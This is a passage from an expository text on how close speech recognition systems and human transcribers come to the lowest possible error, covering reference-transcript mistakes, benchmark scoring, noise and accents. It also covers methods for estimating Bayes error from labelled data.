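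According to Zayats and colleagues, the consortium's researchers classed 95% of the disagreements between careful transcribers as "judgment calls", which involved contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and disfluencies such as repetitions and false starts. The remaining 5% were clear mistakes, which affected only about 0.2% of all words. "Judgment call" is a broad category that includes both choosing between "we're" and "we are" and choosing between two words that sound identical on a bad line, although poor recording quality causes only the second kind of disagreement.

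### Errors made by people and machines

Xiong and colleagues also broke down the errors in the Microsoft study by type. The figures are percentages of the words in the reference transcript, and any small differences from the earlier totals are due to rounding.

| | Wrong words | Missing words | Extra words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, people | 2.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Switchboard, machine | 3.3% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
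| CallHome, people | 4.1% | 6.5% | 0.7% |
| CallHome, machine | 6.5% | 3.3% | 1.4% |

On CallHome, people missed words much more often than they misheard them, while the machine did the opposite. If the transcribers had missed only as many words as the machine, their word error rate would have been about 8%, three percentage points lower than the machine's. On Switchboard, people made the two kinds of error about equally often. After rescoring, Mansfield and colleagues also found that the machine missed 31% fewer words than people on Switchboard and 49% fewer on CallHome.

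Many of the missing words were ones that listeners hardly notice. Mansfield and colleagues classed hesitations, acknowledgements and words that organise a conversation, such as "well", as conversational words. People missed 8% of these on Switchboard and over 13% on CallHome. The machine missed 65% fewer of them than people did, but got 81% more of them wrong. People did better on content words, such as nouns and verbs. On CallHome, the machine was 80% more likely than people were to substitute a wrong word for a content word, and it sometimes split an unfamiliar word into familiar ones, as when "jazzercise" became "jazz exercise".

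The machine's most frequent error was to write an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" where the reference had a hesitation such as "uh". It did this 45 times on CallHome, while people did it 5 times. The two sound similar, but speakers use "uh" to show that they want to continue and "uh-huh" to tell the other person to go on. Stolcke and Droppo think that people rarely confuse them because the difference matters so much in conversation. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the machine learned the confusion from its training data, most of which was transcribed quickly, with the two marked inconsistently. In either case the error is reducible, though it accounts for only about 0.2 points of WER.

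Otherwise, people and the machine made similar errors, most often on short words such as "I", "it", "and" and "the". At a conference in 2017, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors a reference transcript beside one human and one machine transcript, both with their errors highlighted, and asked which was the human one. The visitors, most of whom had some background in speech processing, were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing. They could not listen to the recordings.

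Speakers who were hard for people also tended to be hard for the machine. The correlation between the two error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome, where 1 is a perfect match. Comparing people with the machine also helped to settle whether Switchboard was a fair test. Saon and colleagues suspected that it was too easy because 36 of its 40 speakers also appeared in the data used to train the machines. Microsoft's machine did have a higher average WER on the four new speakers, 7.5% against 5.9%. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these speakers, showed almost the same difference, 7.7% against 6.0%, because the four were harder to understand.

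The correlation could come from difficult speech or from mistakes in the reference transcript, since each such mistake counts as an error against both people and machines. The correlation by itself therefore doesn't show that both were approaching a limit set by the recordings.

### Inattention, convention and inaudible speech

A transcriber's word can differ from the reference because someone wasn't listening closely, because the two transcribers follow different conventions, or because the recording is not enough to determine what the speaker said. Word error rate (WER) counts all three equally, although only the last is irreducible error.

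More careful transcription removes errors of inattention. On CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, while IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. Most of the words that Microsoft's transcribers missed must therefore have been audible, at least to someone who could hear the whole call. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the transcribers may have preferred to omit words they were unsure of, or may have been under pressure to work fast.

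Transcribers who miss words aren't always careless, because people follow speech partly by ignoring its stumbles. Zayats and colleagues compared the original Switchboard transcripts with a later hand-corrected version and found that the first transcribers were especially likely to miss words in disfluent passages. In one call, the speaker said "and also the whole the whole thing", and the first transcript left out the second "the". This omission hardly affects the meaning, but it counts as one error in the error rate, just as a missing "not" would.

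Errors of convention disappear when everyone agrees on the rules. On CallHome, the reference contains the name "Bentsy", which Microsoft's transcribers spelled "Bensi" seven times. The two spellings sound the same, and a list of names would have prevented all seven errors. By contrast, IBM's best transcriber misheard the name and wrote "Benji" ten times. On Switchboard, the most common substitution by Microsoft's transcribers was "hmm" for a hesitation, which counted as an error each time because the scoring rules treat "hmm" as an ordinary word.

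Conventions can affect a large share of the measured error. Researchers at Mississippi State University corrected the Switchboard transcripts and reported that they had reduced the error from about 10% to 2%. When Zayats and colleagues compared the old and new versions of 1,126 conversations, they found a difference of only 5%. The discrepancy may be partly because they ignored some differences of convention, such as "uh-hum" for "uh-huh", and partly because other researchers had already corrected some of the old transcripts.

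Finally, some speech cannot be recovered from the recording. *Transcription Problems*, a page about transcribing such calls, mentions echo, static and clicks on the line, as well as words that speakers break off or mispronounce. Speakers also shorten common words until little of them is left. An error should count as irreducible only if people who know the conventions would still make it however many times they listened to the same audio.

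One confusion in the CallHome results may be of this kind. Microsoft's transcribers wrote "is" 10 times where the reference has "was". IBM's best transcriber, who was more careful and more accurate overall, did so 22 times, and IBM's machine did so 21 times. The two words can sound nearly the same in rapid speech, so the recordings may be ambiguous at these points. Or the reference may be wrong, and IBM's transcriber and machine may both have been marked down for correct answers. The first thing to check would be whether the transcriber and the machine differed from the reference in the same places, but the published counts don't show this.

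Nobody had sorted all the errors in this way by 2017, so the studies gave only an upper bound on the irreducible error. Under the existing reference transcripts and scoring rules, that error was at most about 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome, since one person had achieved those rates. Both figures included missed words, spelling differences and mistakes in the reference transcripts, and later systems and corrected transcripts lowered error rates further.

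## Speech recognition after machines matched human transcribers

The best transcriber in IBM's 2017 experiment had a word error rate (WER) of 5.1% on Switchboard, and Microsoft's next system reached the same figure later that year. Progress then slowed, and the new record IBM set in 2021 was 4.3%, only 0.8 points lower. Much of the remaining error turned out to be mistakes in the reference transcripts used for scoring, although these figures had suggested that telephone speech left little room for improvement over human transcribers.

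### Correcting the Switchboard answer key

In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) rescored output that IBM had shared from its record-setting system. They first hired a linguist to listen to the calls and correct the reference transcripts. The linguist could consult the original transcripts and the work of four commercial services that employ human transcribers, but no machine transcripts.

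Most of the corrections concerned contractions. A program that came with the test had written out every contraction in the reference, so "I'm" became "I am" even when the speaker had clearly said "I'm". The linguist restored whichever form the speaker had used, choosing the contraction when it was impossible to tell. Writing contractions out can make one mistake count twice. If a system transcribes "I'm" as "time", it gets one word wrong, but scoring it against "I am" counts one wrong word and one missing word.

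Faria and colleagues then changed the scoring rules step by step. They kept the transcript from IBM's system the same, except that they removed hesitations and acknowledgements.

| Change | WER of IBM's system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference and scoring files | 4.63% | |
| Newer lists of equivalent words | 4.39% | 0.24 points |
| Corrected reference | 2.72% | 1.67 points |
| Contractions accepted in either form, numbers in one format | 2.63% | 0.09 points |
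| Hesitations such as "uh" removed from the output | 2.45% | 0.18 points |
| Acknowledgements such as "uh-huh" made optional, then removed from the output | 2.37% | 0.08 points |
| Reference scored as one long passage | 2.30% | 0.07 points |

The corrected reference accounts for 72% of the total reduction. The later changes are more debatable, because "uh-huh" can mean "yes" and a reader may want it in the transcript. The 2.7% figure is therefore a better match for the older results than the new record of 2.3%.

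Both figures probably overstate the system's accuracy. Faria and colleagues quote IBM's own warning that most of the test's speakers also appear in the training data and that the developers had tuned the system's settings on the test. The system also received the start and end of each utterance, which a commercial product must find for itself. For the five other systems Faria and colleagues tested, this information lowered the WER by up to 1.3 points.

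Nobody has published a rescoring of IBM's 2017 transcribers against the corrected reference, so the share of their measured error that came from mistakes in the original reference has to be estimated. Correcting the reference lowered the WER of all six systems by 1.7 to 2.4 points. If the correction lowered the WER of IBM's best transcriber by the same amount, reference mistakes accounted for between a third and nearly half of the measured 5.1%, and the transcriber's own error rate was 2.7 to 3.4%. That range agrees with the estimate of about 3% derived from disagreements between careful transcribers. The share due to reference mistakes may be towards the upper end, because a system trained on Switchboard transcripts may have learned some of their mistakes and so improve less when the reference is corrected. The two systems known to have been trained on such calls did improve the least, though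 only slightly less than the others.

Faria and colleagues also scored human transcription services against the corrected reference. The best had a WER of 4.3% and charged $2.75 per minute, and the next best had 4.8% and charged $1.25. Both made about twice as many errors as IBM's system. People tend to leave out words that carry little meaning, which explains only part of the gap, because 97.5% of the words the best service wrote were correct, compared with 98.1% for IBM's system. These were ordinary commercial transcripts, and people who listened as often as IBM's transcribers did in 2017 would probably do better.

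The paper's title refers to another figure, an "oracle" WER of 0.18%. Faria and colleagues used a different system to list up to 10,000 alternatives for each phrase, then picked the best one using the answer key. This shows that the right words were almost always on the list, but not that anyone could choose them from the recording alone, so 0.18% isn't an estimate of the irreducible error.

Another comparison suggested that human transcribers still had room to improve. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's Whisper system, compared Whisper with five professional transcription services on 25 recordings. The four services that relied on people alone were only a fraction of a percentage point better than Whisper. The fifth, whose transcribers worked with software, had the lowest WER, 1.15 percentage points below Whisper's.

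### Current scores and copied mistakes

Developers now compare their systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking that averages results from several datasets. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the top systems have an average WER of about 4.4%. The best system has a WER of around 2% on read speech and 5 to 12% on spontaneous speech. The leaderboard gives only error rates and speeds, with no human scores on the same recordings, so it can't show how these systems compare with people.

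Some of the leading models' advantage comes from reproducing mistakes in the reference transcripts. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a voice AI company, studied this in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*. They used VoxPopuli, a popular test made from speeches in the European Parliament. Its reference transcripts often leave out an opening "thank you, Mr President" that is audible in the recording.

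To find such mistakes, the researchers had four models transcribe every clip and flagged the places where all four transcripts matched each other but not the reference. In a sample, human annotators had made 93% of the same corrections. The flagged mistakes affected about 3% of the words. The researchers then measured how often each of eleven models reproduced them. The six models with the lowest WERs, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18 to 30% of the mistakes. Models with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10%.

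If 3% of the words in the reference transcripts are wrong, a model that copies 18 to 30% of those mistakes lowers its word error rate (WER) by roughly 0.5 to 0.9 points. That is similar to the gap between the six leading models and the rest, so the leaders may be little better at recognising speech.

These models can often identify the right words. When a synthetic voice read the same sentences, many of the models reproduced far fewer of the mistakes. They also reproduced the mistakes less often when the voices were cloned from people who had spoken in the Parliament in June 2026, after the models' training had ended. Five of the models largely stopped copying the mistakes when a few seconds of ordinary conversation were added to the end of a real clip. The models had apparently learned to recognise recordings from the test and to follow the test's conventions when transcribing them.

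On VoxPopuli, a flawless transcript would have a word error rate (WER) of about 3% because the reference transcripts contain mistakes. If a future model scores below that, it must be reproducing some of those mistakes, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it would do on new recordings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has published corrected transcripts for VoxPopuli. Lebryk and colleagues also recommend private test sets and recordings made after a model was trained.

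### Several acceptable transcripts

Some differences from the reference are not mistakes by anyone. For *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,062 people across India describing pictures in Hindi. Three transcribers from the speaker's district independently transcribed each clip. Even after the researchers removed differences in punctuation and annotation marks, all three transcripts differed from one another for 75.5% of the clips. Compared in pairs, the three sets of transcripts differed by 10.4 to 13.3%.

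The researchers therefore counted a word as correct if it matched any of the three transcripts at that point. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten systems, had a WER of 19.0% against the single set of transcripts that gave it the lowest WER, and 12.3% under the new rule. This scoring could be too lenient, because it might accept a mixture of words that nobody would write. To check, annotators listened to 242 clips and compared each with the combined transcript that the scoring had implicitly used for Gemini. They found the combined transcript correct in 241 cases.

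When the researchers scored each set of human transcripts against the other two, the WER was 6.6%. This is not directly comparable with Gemini's 12.3%, because the machines were scored against three transcripts and the people against only two. The third transcript lowered every system's WER by about 2 points, so Gemini's would be roughly 14% with two. Scoring against a single transcript had exaggerated the errors of both people and machines, but even after the correction, the best machine made about twice as many errors as people on this test.

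The right transcript also depends on what the user wants. For *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), one team member read out 106 English messages, sometimes repeating words or correcting a slip. The spoken words differed from the written messages by 4.2%, so a perfect record of the speech would have a WER of about 4% when scored against the written messages. On the messages read in a quiet room, Gemini had a WER of 6.9% in its default mode, which keeps every spoken word, and 3.9% in a mode that removes hesitations and false starts. Someone dictating an email would probably prefer the cleaned-up transcript, but a court might need every spoken word.

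Making reference transcripts more consistent doesn't always reduce errors. Faetar, a minority language of southern Italy, has no standard spelling, and many people had blamed inconsistent reference transcripts for the high error rates in recognizing it. In *Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025), Peckham, Ong and colleagues replaced all variants of a word with a single form in both the training and the test data. The error rate for individual speech sounds rose from 31.6% to 36.2%, because the uniform spelling hid real differences in pronunciation and made the task harder to learn from one hour of speech. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the inconsistencies, but it gives no support to the idea that they were the main obstacle. Peckham and colleagues suspect that poor audio was more important.

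### People and machines in noise

If human listeners were near the ceiling, machines should do no better than people on recordings that people find hard. In *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe English sentences, some clean and some with background noise that ranged from slightly louder than the speech to much quieter. Participants could pause and replay the clips. On the noisy clips, they made nearly three times as many errors as Parakeet, Nvidia's recognition system. Parakeet's word error rate on noisy speech was almost the same as the listeners' on clean speech.

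*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* (Aldholmi, 2026) reports a similar experiment with Arabic sentences and the noise of passengers boarding an aircraft. The listeners included 20 students with normal sight and hearing and 10 blind men with normal hearing. They could replay each sentence as often as they liked.

| Recordings | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| English, clean | 4.9% | Parakeet 3.0%, Whisper 1.9% |
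| English, noisy | 14.4% | Parakeet 5.0%, Whisper 5.9% |
| Arabic, mild noise | Students 5%, blind listeners 2% | Whisper 6% |
| Arabic, severe noise | Students 40%, blind listeners 15% | Whisper 45% |

The English result shows that ordinary listeners were at least 9 points from the ceiling in noise. It doesn't show that machines outperform the best human listeners, because the participants were not professional transcribers. In the Arabic experiment, Whisper's results were statistically indistinguishable from the students', and both missed about 40% of the words. The blind listeners got 85% of the words right from the same recordings, so most of what the students and Whisper missed was still recoverable. Without the blind listeners' results, someone might have concluded that the noise had destroyed all the missed words.

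De Oliveira and colleagues also ran the noisy English clips through five programs designed to make speech clearer. This made the words harder for both people and the best machines to recognise. Parakeet's WER rose from 5% to between 10% and 27%, depending on the program. Such programs can remove information about what the speaker said but cannot add any. They mostly helped the two older recognition systems, which had been the least accurate in noise.

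Errors on whispered speech can also come from the system rather than the recording. Mansoor and colleagues found that Zoom's and OpenAI's dictation services had word error rates of 7.4% and 7.3% on speech read in a quiet room. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7%, mostly because the service left out words, while OpenAI's rose to only 8.8%. The whispered messages all came from one speaker, but systems also differed widely in a separate test with 107 speakers, where four lost 7 to 31% of the whispered words and six lost less than 2%.

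### Overlapping voices

As early as 2006, a machine matched people at separating two voices, though only on a very restricted task. *Monaural speech separation and recognition challenge* (Cooke, Hershey and Rennie, 2010) describes a contest in which each recording mixed two sentences, such as "bin white by A 3 please" and "set green by L 4 please". The task was to report the letter and digit from the sentence that contained "white". Eighteen listeners got 77.7% of the letters and digits right, and IBM's system got 78.4%. *Single Channel Speech Separation Using Factorial Dynamics* (Hershey, Kristjansson and colleagues) reports an error rate of 22.6% for a simpler version of IBM's system, compared with 22.3% for people and 34.2% for the next best entry.

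The machine had several advantages. All the sentences came from a vocabulary of 51 words, and the system had been trained on 500 sentences from each of the 34 possible speakers. The organisers also varied the playback volume for the listeners but not for the machines. IBM's system did better than people when the two sentences came from different speakers of the same sex, but worse when both came from one speaker or when one was much louder than the other.

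The hardest recordings for people were those in which one speaker had said both sentences at nearly the same volume. Listeners scored as low as 52% on these, about what they would get if they heard both letters and both digits correctly and then guessed which belonged with "white". Later systems extracted more from the same set of recordings, which suggests that the listeners' errors were not all due to genuine ambiguity. *Deep Neural Networks for Single-Channel Multi-Talker Speech Recognition* reports an overall error rate of 18.8% for a Microsoft system. *Monaural Multi-Talker Speech Recognition using Factorial Speech Processing Models* (2016) found that specialised systems could do far better than people when the two sentences were about equally loud.

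Little evidence compares people and machines on overlapping voices in natural conversation. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) reports that the average character error rate for two-person conversations recorded on smart glasses rose from 8.6% when at most 5% of the speech overlapped to 14.2% when more than 15% did, but it includes no human comparison. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), Noever and McKee gave people and machines audio puzzles that included overlapping speech. Nine volunteers solved 52%, and the best machine solved 6.9%. This is weak evidence about current systems, because the machines were GPT-4's audio model and small versions of Whisper, and the volunteers apparently heard only 23 puzzles while the machines had 131.

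### Unfamiliar speakers and rare words

Harrington and colleagues tested a version of Whisper on 13 young men with regional accents from Bradford and Leicester. The men talked freely in a quiet room and each wore a microphone, but the system still got about 10% of the words wrong. The three researchers made the reference transcript by correcting the system's output in turn. Reading a transcript first can influence what people hear, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher.

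The researchers could not work out what the speaker had said in 69 places, about one per minute of speech, even after several rounds of listening. The system wrote something in 57 of those places and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. Harrington and colleagues left these passages out of their count. This is common practice and makes sense when there is no agreed answer, but it removes the passages most likely to contain irreducible error.

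Speech that seems unintelligible to most people may be partly intelligible to someone who knows the speaker. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Untrained listeners had a character error rate of 118%, meaning they made more errors than there were characters. Four of the speaker's assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them had 42%, significantly better than a system built specially for this speaker. So whether an error seems unavoidable can depend on the listener's experience.

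Machines can still fall far short of people on children's speech. In *Transcribing Children's Speech*, Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested nine systems on Dutch children reading aloud. The best had a WER of 5.5% on a set with little background noise and 70.4% on noisy recordings of children who were still learning to read. Most of the noisy clips contained a single word, so context could not help. Two annotators judged whether the child had made a mistake in each of these clips, and they disagreed on only about 8.5% of them. That figure is not directly comparable to the WER, because judging whether a word is right is easier than writing down a mispronounced one. But the annotators could hardly have agreed so often if most of the recordings had been unintelligible.

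Speech recognition systems make more errors on rare words, even in clear recordings. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, tested three systems on 500 sentences from audiobooks, using the printed text as the answer key. One system missed 1.5% of common words but 33% of very rare ones, which occur less than about once in three million words. At least one of the other two systems correctly recognised more than half of all the words this system missed, from the same recordings. All three missed the same 22% of the very rare words. Some of those failures may come from unclear speech, but others are spelling differences, as when a system writes "himself" for a character's "hisself". The study included no listening test, so it isn't known how many of these words a person would recognise.

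### The value of a small gain

Lowering the WER from 5% to 2.5% halves the number of corrections, and it has a larger effect on the share of sentences that need none. If each word has the same independent chance p of being wrong, a sentence of n words is entirely correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a sentence of 20 words, this gives:

| WER | 20-word sentences with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
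| 5% | 36% |
| 2.5% | 60% |
| 1% | 82% |

If errors were independent, cutting the word error rate (WER) from 5% to 2.5% would raise the share of flawless 20-word sentences by 24 points. But errors tend to cluster in difficult passages, so more sentences are flawless at both rates and the gain is smaller. If every faulty sentence contained exactly three errors, the share of flawless sentences would rise from 67% to 83%, still a noticeable improvement for someone checking a long transcript.

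A lower WER doesn't guarantee a more useful transcript. *What Do Humans Hear When Interacting?* (2025) found that a speech model had a lower WER than people on recordings of dialogue, but the people's transcripts were closer in meaning to the reference. In the study of regional accents, most of the system's wrong words changed the speaker's meaning.

### Real limits and measurement limits

Two checks help separate a real limit from other causes of a plateau. If correcting the reference transcript or the scoring lowers the word error rate (WER) without any change to the system's transcript, that part of the error came from measurement. If another listener or system gets the words right from the same recording, the error was reducible. Only errors that remain after both checks are good candidates for a real limit.

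By the first check, the plateau on Switchboard was largely a measurement limit, since the answer key and scoring rules accounted for half of the record system's apparent errors. The 3% floor on VoxPopuli is entirely a measurement limit. By the second check, most of the difficulty with noise, whispering and rare words comes from the abilities of particular listeners and systems. The same is probably true of children's speech, though nobody has measured human WER on those recordings.

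The best evidence for a real limit is the 69 passages that three linguists could not make out, though a friend of the speaker might have understood some of them. The unavoidable error for telephone calls is probably at most about 2.7%, roughly half of what the best transcriber's score suggested in 2017, and could be much lower.

Clear speech has a different and simpler limit, a perfect score. Listeners in the English noise experiment got 95.1% of the words right on clean recordings, so a machine could beat them by at most 4.9 points. Whisper beat them by 3 points, making about 60% fewer errors.

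## Estimating the lowest possible error from labelled data

The factory's Bayes error of 10.5% was easy to calculate because the example supplied every probability. In a real task nobody knows the probabilities, so researchers estimate the limit from labelled data. They can compare the labels of similar items, compare several people's answers to the same item, or measure the uncertainty in a sequence of events and convert it into a limit on accuracy. Working systems have beaten some published limits, which showed that those limits were wrong.

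### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new item the label of the most similar item in its training data. The method is crude, but Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that with unlimited data its error rate is at most twice the Bayes error.

With two classes, the reason is fairly simple. Given enough data, the nearest neighbour is practically identical to the new item, so their labels are like two independent draws with the same probabilities. If the less likely class has probability r, the two labels differ with probability 2r(1 − r), and the classifier errs whenever they differ. The best possible predictor errs with probability r. Averaging over all items gives

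R ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R(1 − R)

where R is the Bayes error and R_NN is the nearest-neighbour error. Solving the second inequality for R gives a lower bound:

R ≥ (1 − √(1 − 2R_NN)) / 2

Suppose the nearest-neighbour classifier errs on 10% of items. The Bayes error is then at least (1 − √0.8)/2, or about 5.3%, and at most 10%, because the classifier achieves that error rate.

Where the Bayes error falls within this range depends on how the uncertainty is spread across the items. If the less likely class has a probability of 5.3% for every item, the Bayes error is 5.3%. If 80% of the items are certain and the other 20% are equally likely to belong to either class, the Bayes error is 10%. The factory's photographs are between these extremes. With unlimited data, a nearest-neighbour classifier would err on about 17% of the parts, which puts the Bayes error between 9.4% and 17%. The true value is 10.5%.

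*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) gives the lower bound for C classes as R_NN / (1 + √(1 − C·R_NN/(C − 1))), where R_NN is the error rate of the single-nearest-neighbour classifier. With ten classes and an R_NN of 10%, the bound is 5.1%. Using more neighbours can narrow the range. If a majority vote of the nine nearest neighbours errs on 10% of items in a two-class task, the Bayes error is between 7.5% and 10%. For more than two classes, however, no known bound for several neighbours is as strong as the one for a single neighbour.

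With limited data, the nearest neighbour may be quite unlike the new item, which usually raises the error. Suppose the error would be 10% with unlimited data but is 20% with the data available. The formula then gives a lower bound of 11.3%, which is too high because the Bayes error is at most 10%. Researchers have tried to extrapolate the nearest-neighbour error to unlimited data, but the number of examples this requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements per item, and a photograph has thousands.

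The estimate also depends on what counts as similar. Two copies of a photograph, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ in almost every pixel. Renggli and colleagues found that every estimator they tried needed a better description of the items than the raw data, such as the features a neural network has learned to extract from other images. But features can leave out relevant information, which raises the Bayes error. Since limited data and lost information both tend to push the estimate up, a researcher can try many sets of features and keep the lowest result.

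### Soft labels

Soft labels make it unnecessary to decide which items are similar. If c is the probability of one of two classes, the best possible predictor errs with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller. Ishida and colleagues therefore estimate the Bayes error as

the mean of min(c, 1 − c) over all items

The formula uses neither a model nor the items themselves, so a hospital could apply it to doctors' stated confidence in their diagnoses without releasing any patient records.

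Ishida and colleagues applied this method to acceptance decisions at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, by converting reviewers' average scores into probabilities of acceptance. The estimated Bayes error was between 6.8% and 9.6% in each year from 2017 to 2023. The estimate assumes that, apart from chance, the average score contains everything that affects the decision. If the organisers also considered something else, such as the reviewers' written comments, a predictor with access to it could have a lower error.

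Researchers usually estimate c as the share of annotators who chose a class, which makes the error estimate too low when there are few annotators. The table shows five factory parts, assuming that each annotator independently says "cracked" with probability c. The last two columns give the average result over many repetitions.

| Probability of a crack, c | min(c, 1 − c) | Estimate from 10 annotators | Estimate from 3 annotators |
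|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Mean** | **16%** | **14.8%** | **10.9%** |

For the part with a 0.40 probability of a crack, three annotators agree unanimously 28% of the time, and the formula then counts the uncertainty as zero. Otherwise they split two to one, and it counts the uncertainty as one third, whichever side has the two votes. The estimate therefore averages 0.24, below the true value of 0.40. With only one annotator, no disagreement is possible, so the estimate would be zero for every part. The bias disappears if researchers know from another source which class is more likely, because they can then count the votes against that class.

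Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that having too few annotators can only lower the estimate of the Bayes error on average. Using ten times as many annotators reduces this bias about tenfold for clear items but only about threefold for items near 50–50. For 10,000 items with 50 labels each and a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, they show that the bias is below 0.3 percentage points. An earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues allowed a bias of 56 points.

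### The shrunken photographs

A larger problem arises when the annotators' answers don't reflect the true probabilities. CIFAR-10 is a popular test with photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles. Its creators found the pictures by searching the internet for words such as "frog" and "truck", shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove the mislabelled ones. For a later dataset, CIFAR-10H, about 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test pictures, but they saw only the shrunken versions.

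Ishida and colleagues divided the ten classes into two groups in four different ways, such as animals and artefacts, and estimated the Bayes error from the CIFAR-10H labels. In all four cases, an image-recognition system called Vision Transformer had a lower error than the estimate, which should be impossible. They first suspected that the system had been fitted to the test. Its error rose when they replaced test pictures that also appeared in the training data, and rose further on an entirely new set of pictures, but it stayed below the estimate.

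This happened because the system's score and the estimate relied on different labels. The system's score came from the original labels, which depended largely on the search terms, while the estimate came from people's judgments of tiny images. When Ishida and colleagues instead scored the system against answers drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H annotators, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

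The estimated minimum error was therefore reasonable for predicting what an annotator would say, but much too high for identifying what the photograph showed. For one split of the images into animals and other objects, the system got only 0.05% of the original labels wrong. The small pictures evidently contained information that many annotators had missed.

Ishida and colleagues applied the method to Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They collected several new labels for each test picture and estimated a Bayes error of 3.5% for separating tops, dresses and coats from everything else. A fairly simple neural network had an error of 3.9% when they scored it against answers drawn from the same annotators. Because both figures are based on the same annotators' answers, they can be compared directly, and even a perfect system could improve on the network by only about 0.4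 percentage points at predicting those answers.

### Correcting distorted soft labels

Ushio and colleagues propose a way to correct soft labels like those in CIFAR-10H. It requires one extra label per item from the answer key used to measure error, and it assumes that the annotators' vote shares rank the items correctly, even if the shares themselves are wrong.

Suppose the shares of annotators who call six pictures "animal" are 10%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70% and 90%. Used directly, they give an estimated Bayes error of 28%. The answer key says that the third, fifth and sixth pictures are animals and the others aren't. The correction, called isotonic calibration, looks for probabilities that never fall from one picture to the next and that fit the key as closely as possible. The third and fourth pictures are in the wrong order, so they share a probability of one half:

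| Annotators' share for "animal" | 10% | 30% | 45% | 55% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer key** (1 = animal) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Corrected probability** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The new estimate is (0.5 + 0.5) / 6, or about 17%. Six pictures are far too few for a real estimate, but Ushio and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true Bayes error as the number of items grows, if the order is right. On CIFAR-10, the correction lowered the implausibly high estimate.

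Calibration alone isn't enough to make an estimate of the Bayes error accurate. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the items given a probability of 70% belong to the class. If half of the pictures show animals, probabilities of 50% for every picture are calibrated, but the estimated Bayes error is then 50% even if anyone can tell which pictures show animals.

The assumption about order is also stronger than it looks. In the example, a machine that detects some faint texture might identify the third picture with certainty as an animal and the fourth as a truck. The true Bayes error would then be zero. The correction can't reveal this, because it uses only the order in which the annotators' answers put the pictures.

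### Testing estimators with added noise

Nobody knows the true Bayes error of a real dataset, so it is hard to tell a good estimator from a bad one. Researchers used to test their estimators on synthetic data with known probabilities. Renggli and colleagues object that someone who knows the true error can usually find settings that make an estimator produce it.

FeeBee tests estimators of the Bayes error by replacing a chosen share of a real dataset's labels with random ones. This raises the Bayes error by an amount that can be calculated from the formula for random label noise. The starting value is unknown, but it must lie between zero and the error of the best existing system. On CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, the best system had an error of 0.5%. If half of the labels are random, the Bayes error must therefore be between 45% and 45.25%, and any estimate outside this range is wrong. An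 estimator that always returned zero would be within the possible range on the original data but at least 45 points too low here.

Renggli and colleagues tested seven estimators on three sets of images and three sets of reviews, at eleven levels of label noise, from none to completely random labels. They scored each estimator by how far its results fell outside the possible range, where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 1. The single-nearest-neighbour estimate scored between 0.02 and 0.32 as a lower bound, and did worst on two sets of film reviews. An estimator based on how densely each class fills the space of possible items scored between 0.20 and 0.49.

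When the nearest-neighbour estimates were wrong, they were mostly too high, as expected with limited data and imperfect features. Choosing the features that gave the lowest estimate worked reliably for only two estimators, including the single-neighbour one. For several others, it led to settings that made the estimate far too low. No estimator was best at both the lower and upper bounds, and the single-neighbour method was much worse at the upper bound, where it scored between 0.32 and 0.63.

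Ushio and colleagues used a version of the same test to compare ways of correcting soft labels. Isotonic calibration was among the best three of ten methods on five of six datasets. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, was among the best three on all six, although its assumptions don't match this kind of data and nobody has proved that it should work.

FeeBee's strictness depends on the error of the best existing system. On a set of Yelp reviews, that error was 27.8%, which left a wide range of possible values. An estimator that uses several neighbours got a perfect score there, even though it clearly had trouble tracking the increasing noise. On CIFAR-10, estimates of 0.1% and 0.4% would both pass, so the test can identify a bad estimator but not which of two plausible estimates is right.

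### Entropy and the movements of phone users

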